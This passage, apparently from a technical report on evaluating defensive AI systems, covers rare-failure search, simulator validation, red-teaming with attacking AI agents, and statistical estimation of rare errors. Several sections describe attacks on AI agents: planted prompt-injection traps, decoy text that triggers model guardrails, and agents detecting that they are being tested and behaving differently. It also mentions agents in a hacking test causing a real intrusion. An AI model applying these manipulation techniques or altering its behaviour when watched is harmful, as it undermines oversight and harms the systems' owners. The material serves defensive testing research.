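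Suppose a friendly aircraft's transponder fails on 1 flight in 100, the aircraft strays off its route on 1 flight in 100, and the two events are independent. A sequence containing both has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (natural logarithm −9.2). Another sequence, in which the aircraft dives straight at the battery, has a probability of 1 in a million (natural logarithm −13.8). If both end in a false strike, the search should select the first, which the developer most needs to fix.

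The algorithm does not need access to the internal state of the system it tests. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled program that hid its state. They controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so they could replay any sequence exactly and branch off from it. The search builds a tree of these sequences and uses most of its runs on the promising branches while still trying less-explored ones.

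Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 iterations per encounter. When they gave plain random simulation the same computing time as the search on two-aircraft encounters, it found no near mid-air collisions.

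Some of the failures exposed a design problem that the ACAS X developers already knew about and were working on. In certain three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and the system told all three to hold the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other at similar heights.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near collision. It can't be used as a collision rate, because Lee and colleagues started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then steered them towards one. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure. Lee and colleagues also judged some of the failures to be even rarer than their model implied. In one kind, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Pilots seldom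 do this, partly because they receive an early alert about nearby traffic. The simulator left out this alert, and its sensors were free of noise. Someone who knows the field therefore has to check whether each failure could really happen. To get a rate from a guided search, testers have to weight each run by its true probability, a technique called importance sampling.

### Validating a simulation for a stated use

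Validating a simulation means checking that it matches reality closely enough for a particular purpose. A radar model may be good enough for choosing between two antennas but useless for estimating false strikes on light aircraft. The developer therefore begins by writing down the purpose, such as "estimate the false-strike rate on civilian aircraft, in these four conditions, to within a factor of two". The developer must set the tolerance before anyone sees the results, and must compare the simulation with live data that was not used to tune it.

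Live tests are often scarce for the same reasons that made the simulation necessary. *Test and Evaluation*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, cites a US Navy simulation of defence against missile raids as valuable where safety concerns and limited test ranges restrict live testing. It adds that the results of such models need validation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), scripted test flights cover only a few encounters, in which the aircraft can stay a safe distance apart. One version of ACAS X was also evaluated for nine months in normal operations across the United States. False strikes are easier to check with live tests, because the comparison needs only bystanders and a defensive AI in silent running.

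Imagine an air defence system that its developer has tested both live and in simulation, in four conditions:

| Condition | Share of peacetime encounters | Live false strikes | Live rate | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 10 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 20% | 20 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Crowded airspace | 8% | 30 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Radar jamming | 2% | 40 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.4% |

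The simulation's false-strike rate is right in three conditions but ten times too low under jamming. Weighted by the peacetime shares, its overall rate is 0.14%, against 0.21% in the live trials, a difference that is within the factor of two and that many developers would accept. But if an attack begins and half of all encounters take place under jamming, the simulation gives an overall rate of 0.27%, while the live figures imply 2.1%. Each condition has to pass separately because the simulation is least accurate when there is an opponent.

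A small live trial would probably have missed the problem. If the true false-strike rate is 4%, a trial of 25 jamming encounters has a 36% chance of producing no false strikes. In 200 encounters, the developer would expect eight false strikes at that rate and about one if the simulation is right. If the developer rejected the simulation after four or more false strikes, they would catch the error 96% of the time and wrongly reject a correct simulation less than 1% of the time.

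Lower rates require more live encounters. At a simulated rate of 2.2 per million, the limit in the Patriot example, the same check for a tenfold error would take about 360,000 live encounters in each condition. Four conditions would take about 1.44 million, more than the 1.35 million needed to test the system without a simulation.

Checking the simulator by comparing its scores with live ones takes far fewer encounters than counting strikes. Suppose the simulator produces the bell curve of bystander scores from the earlier threshold example, with a standard deviation of 1 and about 3 false strikes in 100,000. If live scores actually have a standard deviation of 1.1, the true rate is about 14 in 100,000. Detecting that difference by counting strikes takes roughly 100,000 live encounters, but the scores of 1,000 bystanders are enough to show that the spread is 10% wider than simulated. This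 works only if the most extreme scores follow the same curve as the rest, which 1,000 encounters cannot confirm.

### Why matching known threats is not enough

In the worked example, suppose the simulator treats jamming only as extra radar noise, but the real jammer also blocks friendly transponder replies. Trials in clear weather, rain or crowded airspace could not reveal this error, however many were run, because none of them involves a jammer. If the simulator's results match those trials, that supports only the parts of the model that the trials exercise. Simulating a new opponent correctly may depend on a part that no live trial has tested, or on something the model omits.

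Developers usually tune a simulator by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the threats they have data on. Several different settings may fit those threats equally well and still give very different results for a new one. To check for this, a developer can keep all the settings that fit and simulate the new threat with each of them. If the false-strike rates range from 0.1% to 3%, the data on known threats are not enough to determine the rate for the new one. If the rates are close, the developer can be more confident but not certain, because all the settings share the same basic model, which could itself be wrong.

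Some evidence from tests on other drones also applies to hostile ones. Radio waves travel the same way whoever owns the drone, so a radar model checked on drones flying at 50 and 150 kilometres per hour is probably also valid at 100. The opponent's tactics are much harder to predict from earlier ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem whether defences trained under fixed models still work when sensors, detection gaps and attackers' behaviour differ.

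### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

The best-known simulation that misled its users was built for the intrusion-detection trials that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000), Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain that the testers simulated the traffic of an Air Force base so they could launch attacks without disrupting a working network and share the data without exposing private messages. Software imitated hundreds of users sending email, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. In 1999, the testers added more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and the detectors raised fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

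False alarms come from harmless traffic, so the number in a test depends on how realistic the simulated harmless traffic is. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), found no published evidence that detectors would raise false alarms at a similar rate on real and simulated traffic, and argued that the evaluators should have provided it. Real internet traffic is full of malformed packets and accidental floods that look hostile, and as far as McHugh could tell, the evaluators had left these out. The simulated traffic was also suspiciously light, at perhaps a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second.

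Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that the traffic was lighter than at some large sites, but said that it matched the levels measured at a small Air Force base. They also reported that a detector the Air Force used had false-alarm rates similar to those of a simple keyword-matching system in the 1998 evaluation. This is some evidence that the traffic was realistic, but oddities that affect a detector trained to recognise normal traffic may have little effect on a system that looks for fixed keywords.

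Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the realism of the data by building a detector that they said could not possibly work. It looked at one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. It recorded which values occurred in attack-free training traffic, then raised an alarm at any new value. The best version, which watched the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. That result would have put it among the top systems in the original contest.

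They then mixed in about the same amount of real traffic from a university server, in both training and testing:

| Byte watched | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

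The address detector had worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any attacker looked new. The university server had received connections from 24,924 addresses, so in training the detector had probably seen every possible value of the address byte it checked and could flag nothing as new. False alarms rose more than tenfold for the time-to-live counter and from zero to 1,664 for the destination port, although the traffic had only doubled.

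The time-to-live counter falls by one each time a packet passes through a router. Many simulated attacks stood out because their counters were one lower than those of harmless packets. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the testers generated the attacks and the background on different machines. A test of a defensive AI could go wrong in the same way if one program draws the hostile drones and another draws the airliners.

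More serious detectors also did worse on mixed traffic. One that learned rules from normal traffic caught 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data, both at 100 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan judged that 56% of the 87 detections and 83% of the 30 were for legitimate reasons. Their real traffic came from only one server and contained a few attacks, so these numbers would differ elsewhere. The results fit Axelsson's suspicion that false-alarm rates in the trials were steady because the background traffic didn't vary. KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, reported that researchers were still using the simulated data because they had nothing better.

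### The gap in current cyber defence

Developers now train many network defences in a simulator and test them on an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66% when the developers of CybORG, a widely used simulator, moved trained defences to an emulator built to match it. They do not give the rate in the simulator, so the size of the drop is unclear.

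Nyberg and colleagues trained their defences on 2 million simulated steps before moving them to the range. They do not report a simulated score for comparison either. Against the Guided attacker, adding simulated users as bystanders more than doubled the disruption cost for all three automated defences, mainly because the users set off false alerts. The best defence's disruption cost rose from 1,541 to 4,157. Three people with experience in log analysis averaged 815 on the same job with users present.

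The best automated defence had trained in a simulator with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. An otherwise identical defence that trained without these errors had a disruption cost of 11,770, nearly three times as high. Training with errors helped even though the simulated rate was well below the 3.3% false-alert rate that Nyberg and colleagues measured on the range.

They also list unplanned differences between the simulator and the range. A defence could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator but not on the range, where someone had forgotten to install monitoring software on the attacker's entry machine, so the defence could not reach it. Commands to shut down a machine sometimes failed, and one type of attack step never produced an alert. In an early version, simulated users kept switching machines back on after the defence had turned them off.

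The range was a simulation with scripted users and an automated attacker. Du and Kiekintveld likewise state that their "operational network" is emulated, without real attackers or users. Neither study measured how many false strikes the same defence would make in a working company.

### Ranking designs and estimating rates

Simulation is more dependable for comparing designs than for estimating how often one will fail, because the designs being compared face the same errors in the model. Lee and colleagues cite studies that ran the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, through three large sets of simulated encounters. ACAS X had the lower risk of a near collision in every set, by 17% to 54%. Its own risk, however, varied more than a hundredfold across the sets, from about 1.7 in 10,000 to 1.9 in 100.

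Replaying real recordings also lets testers compare two versions of a system on the same encounters. The Institute for Defense Analyses describes a laboratory test in which US Navy sonar operators worked through recorded submarine encounters using an old and a new version of their software. Median detection times were 46% shorter with the new version. A decade of trials at sea had never shown a significant improvement from one version to the next, partly because two versions never faced the same encounter.

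A ranking of designs can still be wrong if the model's errors favour one of them, as they favoured Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector. The ranking is more reliable if it holds across several adversaries and several sets of bystanders.

A developer can treat a simulated false-strike rate as an estimate of the real one only if the simulator draws encounters in the proportions expected in use, rather than searching for failures. Live bystander trials must also have confirmed the rate, or at least the scores, in every condition that contributes much to the total. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI test results are hard to generalise, and defers more detailed discussion of validating data and models to future releases.

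Without live confirmation, the result holds only if its assumptions do, so the developer should report them with it. In the worked example, suppose the developer does not know whether the false-strike rate under jamming is 0.4% or 4%, or whether jamming will affect 2% or 50% of encounters. The developer would then have to report an overall rate between 0.14% and 2.1%. More simulated runs would not narrow that range. A million runs under jamming would put the simulated rate between 0.39% and 0.41%, even if the live rate were 4%.

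## Using red teams and substitute AI agents as the opponent

A stand-in is a real person, machine or AI agent, rather than a simulation, that plays the hostile system in a test. It can try things nobody planned, and the defensive AI encounters it through real sensors or a real network. But a stand-in is not really hostile, and some of its differences from a hostile system are directly relevant to false strikes.

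### What stand-ins share with a real opponent

A human red team is a group of skilled attackers that an organisation asks to break into its own systems. Red-teamers plan as human opponents do and change the plan when something fails. But they know they are in an exercise, and they work to a schedule and a contract. The contract rules out some of the tactics that matter most for false strikes. For example, a red team can't route an attack through a customer's computer without the customer's consent, as a real intruder could.

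People are also a poor substitute for AI attackers. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with the behaviour of 47 human red-teamers. Decoys worked on the AI models, but for different reasons than they work on people. A defence that does well against a human red team may therefore do badly against an AI agent, and vice versa.

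For air defence, the stand-in is a target drone of about the right size and speed, or a friendly jet whose pilot copies an enemy's attack profile. Its radar return and flight path can be close to those of a real attacker. It usually lacks the opponent's jammers and decoys, and safety rules keep it well away from airliners, so the test can't show what happens when a hostile drone flies close to an airliner. Friendly jets also make the test harder to score, because a defensive AI that recognises one and holds fire has arguably made the right decision, but the testers will record a miss. To avoid this, they have to disguise whatever gives away the jet's true identity.

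Commercial AI agents told to attack can be the same software that real attackers use. *Context Bombs* (2026), a trial by the decoy vendor Tracebit, cites a June 2026 report from Anthropic that attackers were misusing its models through its coding agent, Claude Code. But these stand-ins are not fully free to do harm. Tracebit told its agents to act as red-teamers and do as much as they could without destroying anything. Anthropic had given Tracebit an exemption for security testing, but only for the Opus model, and the guardrails on another Anthropic model, Fable, blocked the test completely. Testers can therefore use only models whose providers or safeguards let them attack, a limit that does not apply to criminals who have removed a model's safeguards.

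Developers can also make a stand-in hostile by removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, or by training it to beat a particular defence. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) took the second approach in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Their defence plants misleading text where an attacking agent will read it. They trained GPT-4o on 2,000 examples, half of them containing such traps, and the share of traps that worked fell from 84% to 11%. The trained attacker also misclassified 49% of clean data as traps, and the researchers considered it too cautious to be much use. The test was also easy, because its items were rewordings of the training examples. Training can produce an agent that will attack where commercial agents won't, but it prepares that agent for the traps its trainers already knew about.

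An AI stand-in may also work out that it is being watched. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified decoy machines in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the usual clues, and in 19% when they didn't. An agent that recognises a decoy may avoid it, or may behave better than it would elsewhere. But testers can't assume that a model will hold back during a test. The models behind the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at the time. Reading the agents' transcripts for remarks about being tested takes little effort, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

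### Three trials against attacking AI agents

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, the 2024 study of Mantis, is now mainly of historical interest because attacking models have improved so much. It ran three attack agents, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines rated "very easy". An attacker won by finding a secret file within 30 rounds. Mantis won if the attacker failed and Mantis either took control of the attacker's machine or kept the agent busy with a pointless task. Across 45 combinations of agent, model, machine and defence, each run ten times, Mantis won about 95% of the time. Without Mantis, the agents found the file in six to ten of the ten runs, depending on the combination.

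The easy machines were a sensible choice. The best of the three agents failed all five attempts on each of two harder, undefended machines, so its failure against defended versions would have shown nothing about the defence. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' main trial has this weakness on four of its 11 practice machines. One agent attacked the machines three times with the defence and three times without. It never got into a defended machine, but it also never got into those four when they were undefended.

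Tracebit's July 2026 trial used stronger attackers and a more realistic target, a cloud account with about 300 resources and ten planted attack paths. The defence was a decoy containing text that triggers the attacking model's safety guardrails, so it refuses to continue. Across 152 runs with five models, the share that completed at least one attack path fell from 91% to 15%, and the share that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%.

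This defence relies on guardrails that the stand-in has but a determined opponent may not. Commercial models have them because companies sell those models to the public, and an attacker can choose a model without them. Tracebit acknowledged that it had not tested models stripped of their safeguards. Some attackers evidently do rent mainstream models, and Tracebit's 15% is a reasonable guide to them, but it may be far too low for the rest.

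Tracebit's October follow-up, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), added other kinds of trap, such as fake documents that steer the agent away from real targets. It covered 773 runs with seven models. With all nine techniques in place, the share of runs that reached an objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. Tracebit left out runs in which the model refused the task or its provider blocked it, so that a refusal would not count as a success for the traps. Tracebit also found that more capable models were harder to deceive.

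All these trials need a second control, in which the weakness is repaired and the defence is off. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had an AI agent try to steal records from a small web service that leaked a real access key. The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions. It succeeded in none when Ghifiardi only closed the leak, and in none when Ghifiardi also planted a fake key as a trap. The trap therefore prevented no more thefts than the repair alone, though it did detect the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions. This comparison matters a great deal for a defensive AI that can harm bystanders, because a repair that works equally well can't strike anyone.

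### None of the three measured false strikes

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* and the studies of Mantis and of Tracebit's decoys report no trials on legitimate agents, but each gives a reason to expect few false strikes.

Mantis acts only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, which its designers take as a sign of malice. But one decoy counts as exploited when a visitor logs in to a file server anonymously, and anonymous login is a standard way to share public files. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require that planted text not confuse legitimate users, but they didn't check whether it did. The "false-positive rate" in their tables is the rate at which the attacker mistakes clean data for a trap, so it doesn't measure effects on bystanders.

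Tracebit argues that an intruder will read every secret it can find, while a maintenance agent will read only the one it needs. It also suggests choosing text that affects only models the defender does not use. Both ideas are plausible, but the second does little to protect a supplier or customer whose agent runs on one of the targeted models. Tracebit gives no figures to support either idea.

A high hit rate doesn't show that a defence strikes only hostile systems, because testers calculate it entirely from encounters with hostile systems. A defence that strikes everything has a hit rate of 100%. Axelsson's hypothetical detector caught every intrusion whether its precision was 66% or 2%, so testers could not have distinguished the two cases in a trial with only attackers.

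Ghifiardi included legitimate agents alongside the attackers, but on a very small scale. Any client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes. In each of three engagements with AI models, one agent played a legitimate client. One of these three agents had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used it instead and lost access. Another saw the fake key and ignored it, and the third ran out of time. One strike among three legitimate clients is compatible with a false-strike rate as high as 86%, so the result can't be used as an estimate. It does disprove the assumption behind most decoys, that only an intruder would touch them.

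In a separate test, a scripted legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the defence had cut off an attacker, which shows that the cut-off was narrow. But the requests all came from one program that had no reason to touch the decoy, so for measuring false strikes they are closer to one encounter than to 100.

### Mixing stand-ins and bystanders in one trial

A better design exposes the defensive AI to both groups at the same time. Someone outside the test team keeps a sealed list of who is playing which part. The operators, meaning anyone who can adjust the firing threshold or override a decision, don't see it until the trial is over. If they knew the attack would start at nine, they would watch more closely at nine and let more through at eight. Afterwards, the testers can ask the operators to guess who played which part. If the operators guess much more accurately than the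 system's output would allow, something else revealed who the stand-ins were.

The defensive AI must not get hints about which systems are stand-ins either. If all the stand-ins connect from one office and all the bystanders from elsewhere, it can separate them by address, much as detectors could use a packet counter in the 1999 DARPA data. Borrowing the idea of Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector, the testers can try before the trial to tell the groups apart using only features that ought to be irrelevant, such as address or time of day. If a crude rule succeeds, they need to fix the set-up.

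Testers also have to give the stand-ins a reason to cause false strikes. A red team that earns points only for stealing data will ignore the bystanders. It should earn points in two other ways:

- It passes as a bystander, by reaching its goal without being struck. This tests whether the operators will have to lower the threshold, which puts real bystanders at risk.
- It makes a bystander look hostile, for example by sending traffic through a bystander's account or by flying a drone so close behind a friendly aircraft that the radar merges them.

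The bystanders do their normal work and earn their reward for finishing it. They should include legitimate AI agents, since Ghifiardi's result suggests that these make mistakes a scripted client would not. The bystanders or their owners must agree beforehand to take part. If the bystanders are software, the testers can let the defensive AI strike copies of them and restore the copies afterwards. If they are aircraft, the testers must only record the AI's decisions to strike, as in silent running.

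The most useful comparison is between the same kinds of bystander under different attackers. Suppose the testers run 3,000 bystander encounters in each of three conditions:

| Condition | False strikes | False-strike rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers present | 0 | 0% (upper bound 0.1%) |
| Attackers who ignore the bystanders | 3 | 0.1% |
| Attackers who try to incriminate the bystanders | 60 | 2% |

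A trial on bystanders alone would have produced only the top row. The false-strike rate in use depends on how often opponents try to incriminate bystanders, so the bottom row alone doesn't predict it. If opponents do this in 5% of bystander encounters during an attack and ignore the bystanders in the other 95%, the overall rate is about 0.2%, and that 5% of encounters accounts for half the false strikes. The developer should report the rows separately so that an operator with better information about the opponent can combine them differently.

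Precision measured in a mixed trial should be adjusted to the rate of hostile encounters expected in use before it is quoted, because testers include a far higher proportion of attackers than the system will normally meet. If the system strikes 45 of 50 stand-in attackers and 5 of 950 bystanders, its precision in the trial is 90%. At the same strike rates, its precision in use would be under 2% if 1 encounter in 10,000 were hostile.

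### Holding out whole families of attacker

Developers normally use stand-ins to tune a defence as well as to test it, and a defence usually does well against attackers it was tuned on. Holding back a random tenth of the attacks for the test doesn't solve this problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector of prompt injection, which is text that an attacker uses to insert instructions into an AI model's input. With a random tenth held back, the detector's accuracy was 100%, because the held-back attacks came from the same templates as the training ones. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the attacks in the test belonged to three types that were new to the detector.

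The remedy is to hold out a whole family of stand-ins, a group similar enough that success against one predicts success against the others. A family might be the agents built on one AI model, or the drones from one manufacturer. With eight families, the developer tunes the defence on seven, fixes the threshold and tests on the eighth. The developer then repeats the process from the untuned system, holding out a different family each time, until every family has been held out once.

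Some defences work against attacks or models they were not developed on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract an AI model's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from unseen families, with no false alarms. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues developed their traps on GPT-4o and then tried them on three other models. Averaged over all techniques, the traps worked 55% of the time on GPT-4o and between 62% and 68% on the others, so they showed no sign of being fitted too closely to GPT-4o.

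To measure false strikes, testers also need to hold out whole kinds of bystander, which they often forget to do. The study of prompt leakage held out attacks by family but divided its harmless prompts 70/20/10 between training, validation and testing. It reported no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless prompts per test, but that result may not predict how the detector would treat unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a better set-up, holding out each of 17 collections of text in turn. Five of the collections are entirely harmless, so some rounds test a detector only on harmless text from a source that was not in its training data. A developer of a network defence could likewise hold out all the traffic from one customer, or all the legitimate agents built on one model.

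Deciding what counts as a separate family takes judgment. *When Benchmarks Lie* began with 18 collections but merged two because both used the same instructions for the same password game. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors on 12 families of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Three of the 12 use the same method of persuasive rewording, each with a different AI model doing the rewording. The prompts in another family all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end, so the family was far less varied than its size suggested. The paper's testers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

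### What eight clean families can show

Suppose a developer defines trouble as a false-strike rate above the agreed limit while a given family is attacking. The developer tests eight held-out families, and none causes trouble. Let *q* be the chance that a new family will. If families are independent draws from one source, the chance of eight clean results is (1 − *q*)^8. Setting this to 5%, as for bystander trials, gives the upper bound:

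q = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Even after a perfect result, then, the chance that the next family causes trouble could be as high as 31%. (The rule of three would give 3/8, or 37.5%, because it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

| Families tested | Upper bound if none causes trouble | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
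| 59 | 5% | 8% |

More runs per family do not lower these figures. The developer might test 1.35 million bystander encounters under attack from each of the eight families, 10.8 million in all, and establish that the false-strike rate under each stays within the Patriot limit of 2.2 per million. It would still have only eight families from which to predict how the system responds to a ninth. Likewise, longer trials at 50 sites could not replace trials at more sites. Too few runs per family do add uncertainty, though, because a family that causes no false strikes in 100 encounters could still cause them 3% of the time.

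Tracebit's October results show how misleading a count of runs can be. With all nine techniques in place, four of the seven models reached no objective in a combined 40 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 7% on an attacker's success rate. But GLM succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and Astra in 8. A developer who tested only the first four models would have reported a success rate of at most 7%, and could then have met an attacker that succeeded 80% of the time. Counting the four model families instead of the 40 runs gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance that the next model gets through, which much better describes what that developer would have known.

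The 31% is an upper bound, not a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's track record would put the chance of trouble from the ninth family at 1 in 10. That risk may be acceptable for a defence whose worst mistake is to lock a customer out for 15 minutes, but it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for one that fires missiles.

In a rotation, each of the eight tests uses a defence tuned on the other seven families, but the deployed version has usually been tuned on all eight. It is probably somewhat better than the tested versions, though nobody has tested it on an unfamiliar family. The eight versions also share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent. A developer with the resources should hold back one more family until the design is final, then test on it once to check for gross errors.

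The most important assumption is that the next opponent is drawn at random from the same source as the eight. Testers usually choose families because somebody has published them or because a provider allows their use, and opponents don't choose their tools that way. The assumption also fails when an opponent studies the defence and adapts to it.

Developers can at least choose substitute agents from a source closer to the opponents they expect. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that identify which of 15 candidate AI models is driving an attack from the way it answers routine requests, with about 90% accuracy. They suggest that defenders could use this to test against the software they encounter. A developer could run such decoys for a few months and draw model families at random from the recorded attackers. That sample would miss attackers who recognise decoys. When the method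 relies on an agent's writing style, it also misidentifies an unfamiliar model as the most similar known one.

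## Estimating errors too rare to observe directly

A developer who estimates an error rate by counting needs about 100 errors to get a standard error of 10%, meaning the estimate is typically off by about a tenth of the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, that takes about 100/*p* runs, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, 3 million error-free runs are enough to show that the rate is below one in a million, but not how far below.

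Three methods can estimate rare error rates with far fewer runs than direct observation needs. Importance sampling makes errors common in the test, then corrects the estimate to account for that. Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, defines a series of near misses, each closer to an error, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one to the next. Extreme-value extrapolation fits a line to the highest risk scores in a test and extends it to estimate the probability of scores too high to have appeared. Since 2025, researchers have tried all three on language models, which could make the strike decision in a defensive AI for computer networks. The first two methods provoke errors, so testers have to use them in simulation or with the strikes disabled.

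### Importance sampling

Suppose an air defence system strikes a friendly aircraft when three independent things go wrong on one flight: the transponder fails, the aircraft strays off its route, and the radar briefly loses track of it. Each happens on 1 flight in 100, so all three coincide on one flight in a million. The testers alter the simulator so that each happens on 46.4% of flights, which makes all three coincide on about 10% (0.464³ ≈ 0.1).

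To correct for the alteration, the testers give each run *x* a weight:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of that run in the ordinary simulator and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered one. The testers add up the weights of the runs that ended in a false strike and divide by the total number of runs. In the example, every false strike has a weight of (0.01/0.464)³, or about 1 in 100,000. The testers expect 90 false strikes in 900 runs, which gives 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The standard error on 90 strikes is about 9, or 10%. The ordinary simulator would need 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

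The weights are rarely so equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part depends on *r*, the share of altered runs that end in an error. The second depends on *D*, which measures how unevenly the altered runs cover the different ways an error can happen. When all the weights are equal, *D* is zero. If *r* is 10% and *D* is zero, the bracket is 9, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes 900 runs. With the same *r* and a *D* of 10, it takes 10,900 runs.

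### When the altered runs miss a route

Suppose the system also strikes a friendly aircraft when the radar merges it with a hostile drone close behind, and that this is as likely as the three-fault route. The true rate is then two in a million. If the altered simulator contains no drones, its 900 runs still give an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10% and a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 per million. The estimate is half the true rate, and the developer can't tell this from the runs, because the error bar reflects only the variation among the errors that occurred.

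Adding drones helps only if the second route turns up often enough. Suppose it turns up once in 100,000 altered runs and has a weight of 0.1. More than 99% of 900-run tests would miss it and give an estimate of about one in a million. A test that included it once would give an estimate of about 112 in a million. The method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a developer normally runs the test once.

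The usual protection is a defensive mixture, in which some of the runs come from the unaltered simulator. If a share α of the runs are altered, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so with half of them altered, no weight can exceed 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, used this cap to derive an upper bound that holds for any number of runs. At 95% confidence it is

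estimate + √(2V ln 40/N) + 7 ln 40/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results. In their test on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than the standard one as the number of runs grew.

For very rare errors, though, the last term is large compared with the error rate. With half the runs altered, it is about 17/*N*, so after 900 runs the bound cannot be below 1.9%, which is useless for checking a rate of one in a million. Getting the last term alone down to one in a million takes about 17 million runs, nearly six times as many as the rule of three requires. The estimate needs only 900 runs because it assumes that the altered runs reach every important route, and a guarantee without that assumption again takes millions of runs.

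### Importance sampling on language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, so the same input can lead to different decisions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times, picking tokens at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

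A defensive AI that decides by generating text could have the same hidden risk. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking a harmless client each time it assesses that client, the chance that it strikes the client within 1,000 assessments is about 1%.

To measure such chances, Angell and colleagues shifted the model's internal activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000.

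Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment (September 2026), trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested it on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the events, a particular token appeared in a short output. Such events have little to do with safety, but the researchers could calculate their true rates independently, down to about one in a billion.

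For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method, including its training, took on average less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling. In one group of ten such events, with outputs of 50 tokens, it needed about 1,100 samples, while plain sampling needed 92 million. However, estimates only had to fall within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time.

The savings were much smaller for compound events. When three given tokens all had to appear, the best saving was 35-fold if their order mattered and 11-fold if it didn't. For the more common compound events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. A false strike by an AI agent is probably closer to a compound event, because the agent has to misjudge a client, decide to act and issue a working command. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

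### Extrapolating from a model with more failures

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published in October, start from two versions of a model, one before and one after training that makes a failure rarer. A developer who has trained a defensive AI to spare bystanders would have such a pair. ALE exaggerates the difference between them in the direction of more failures. For each possible next token *u*,

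log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α × [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − constant

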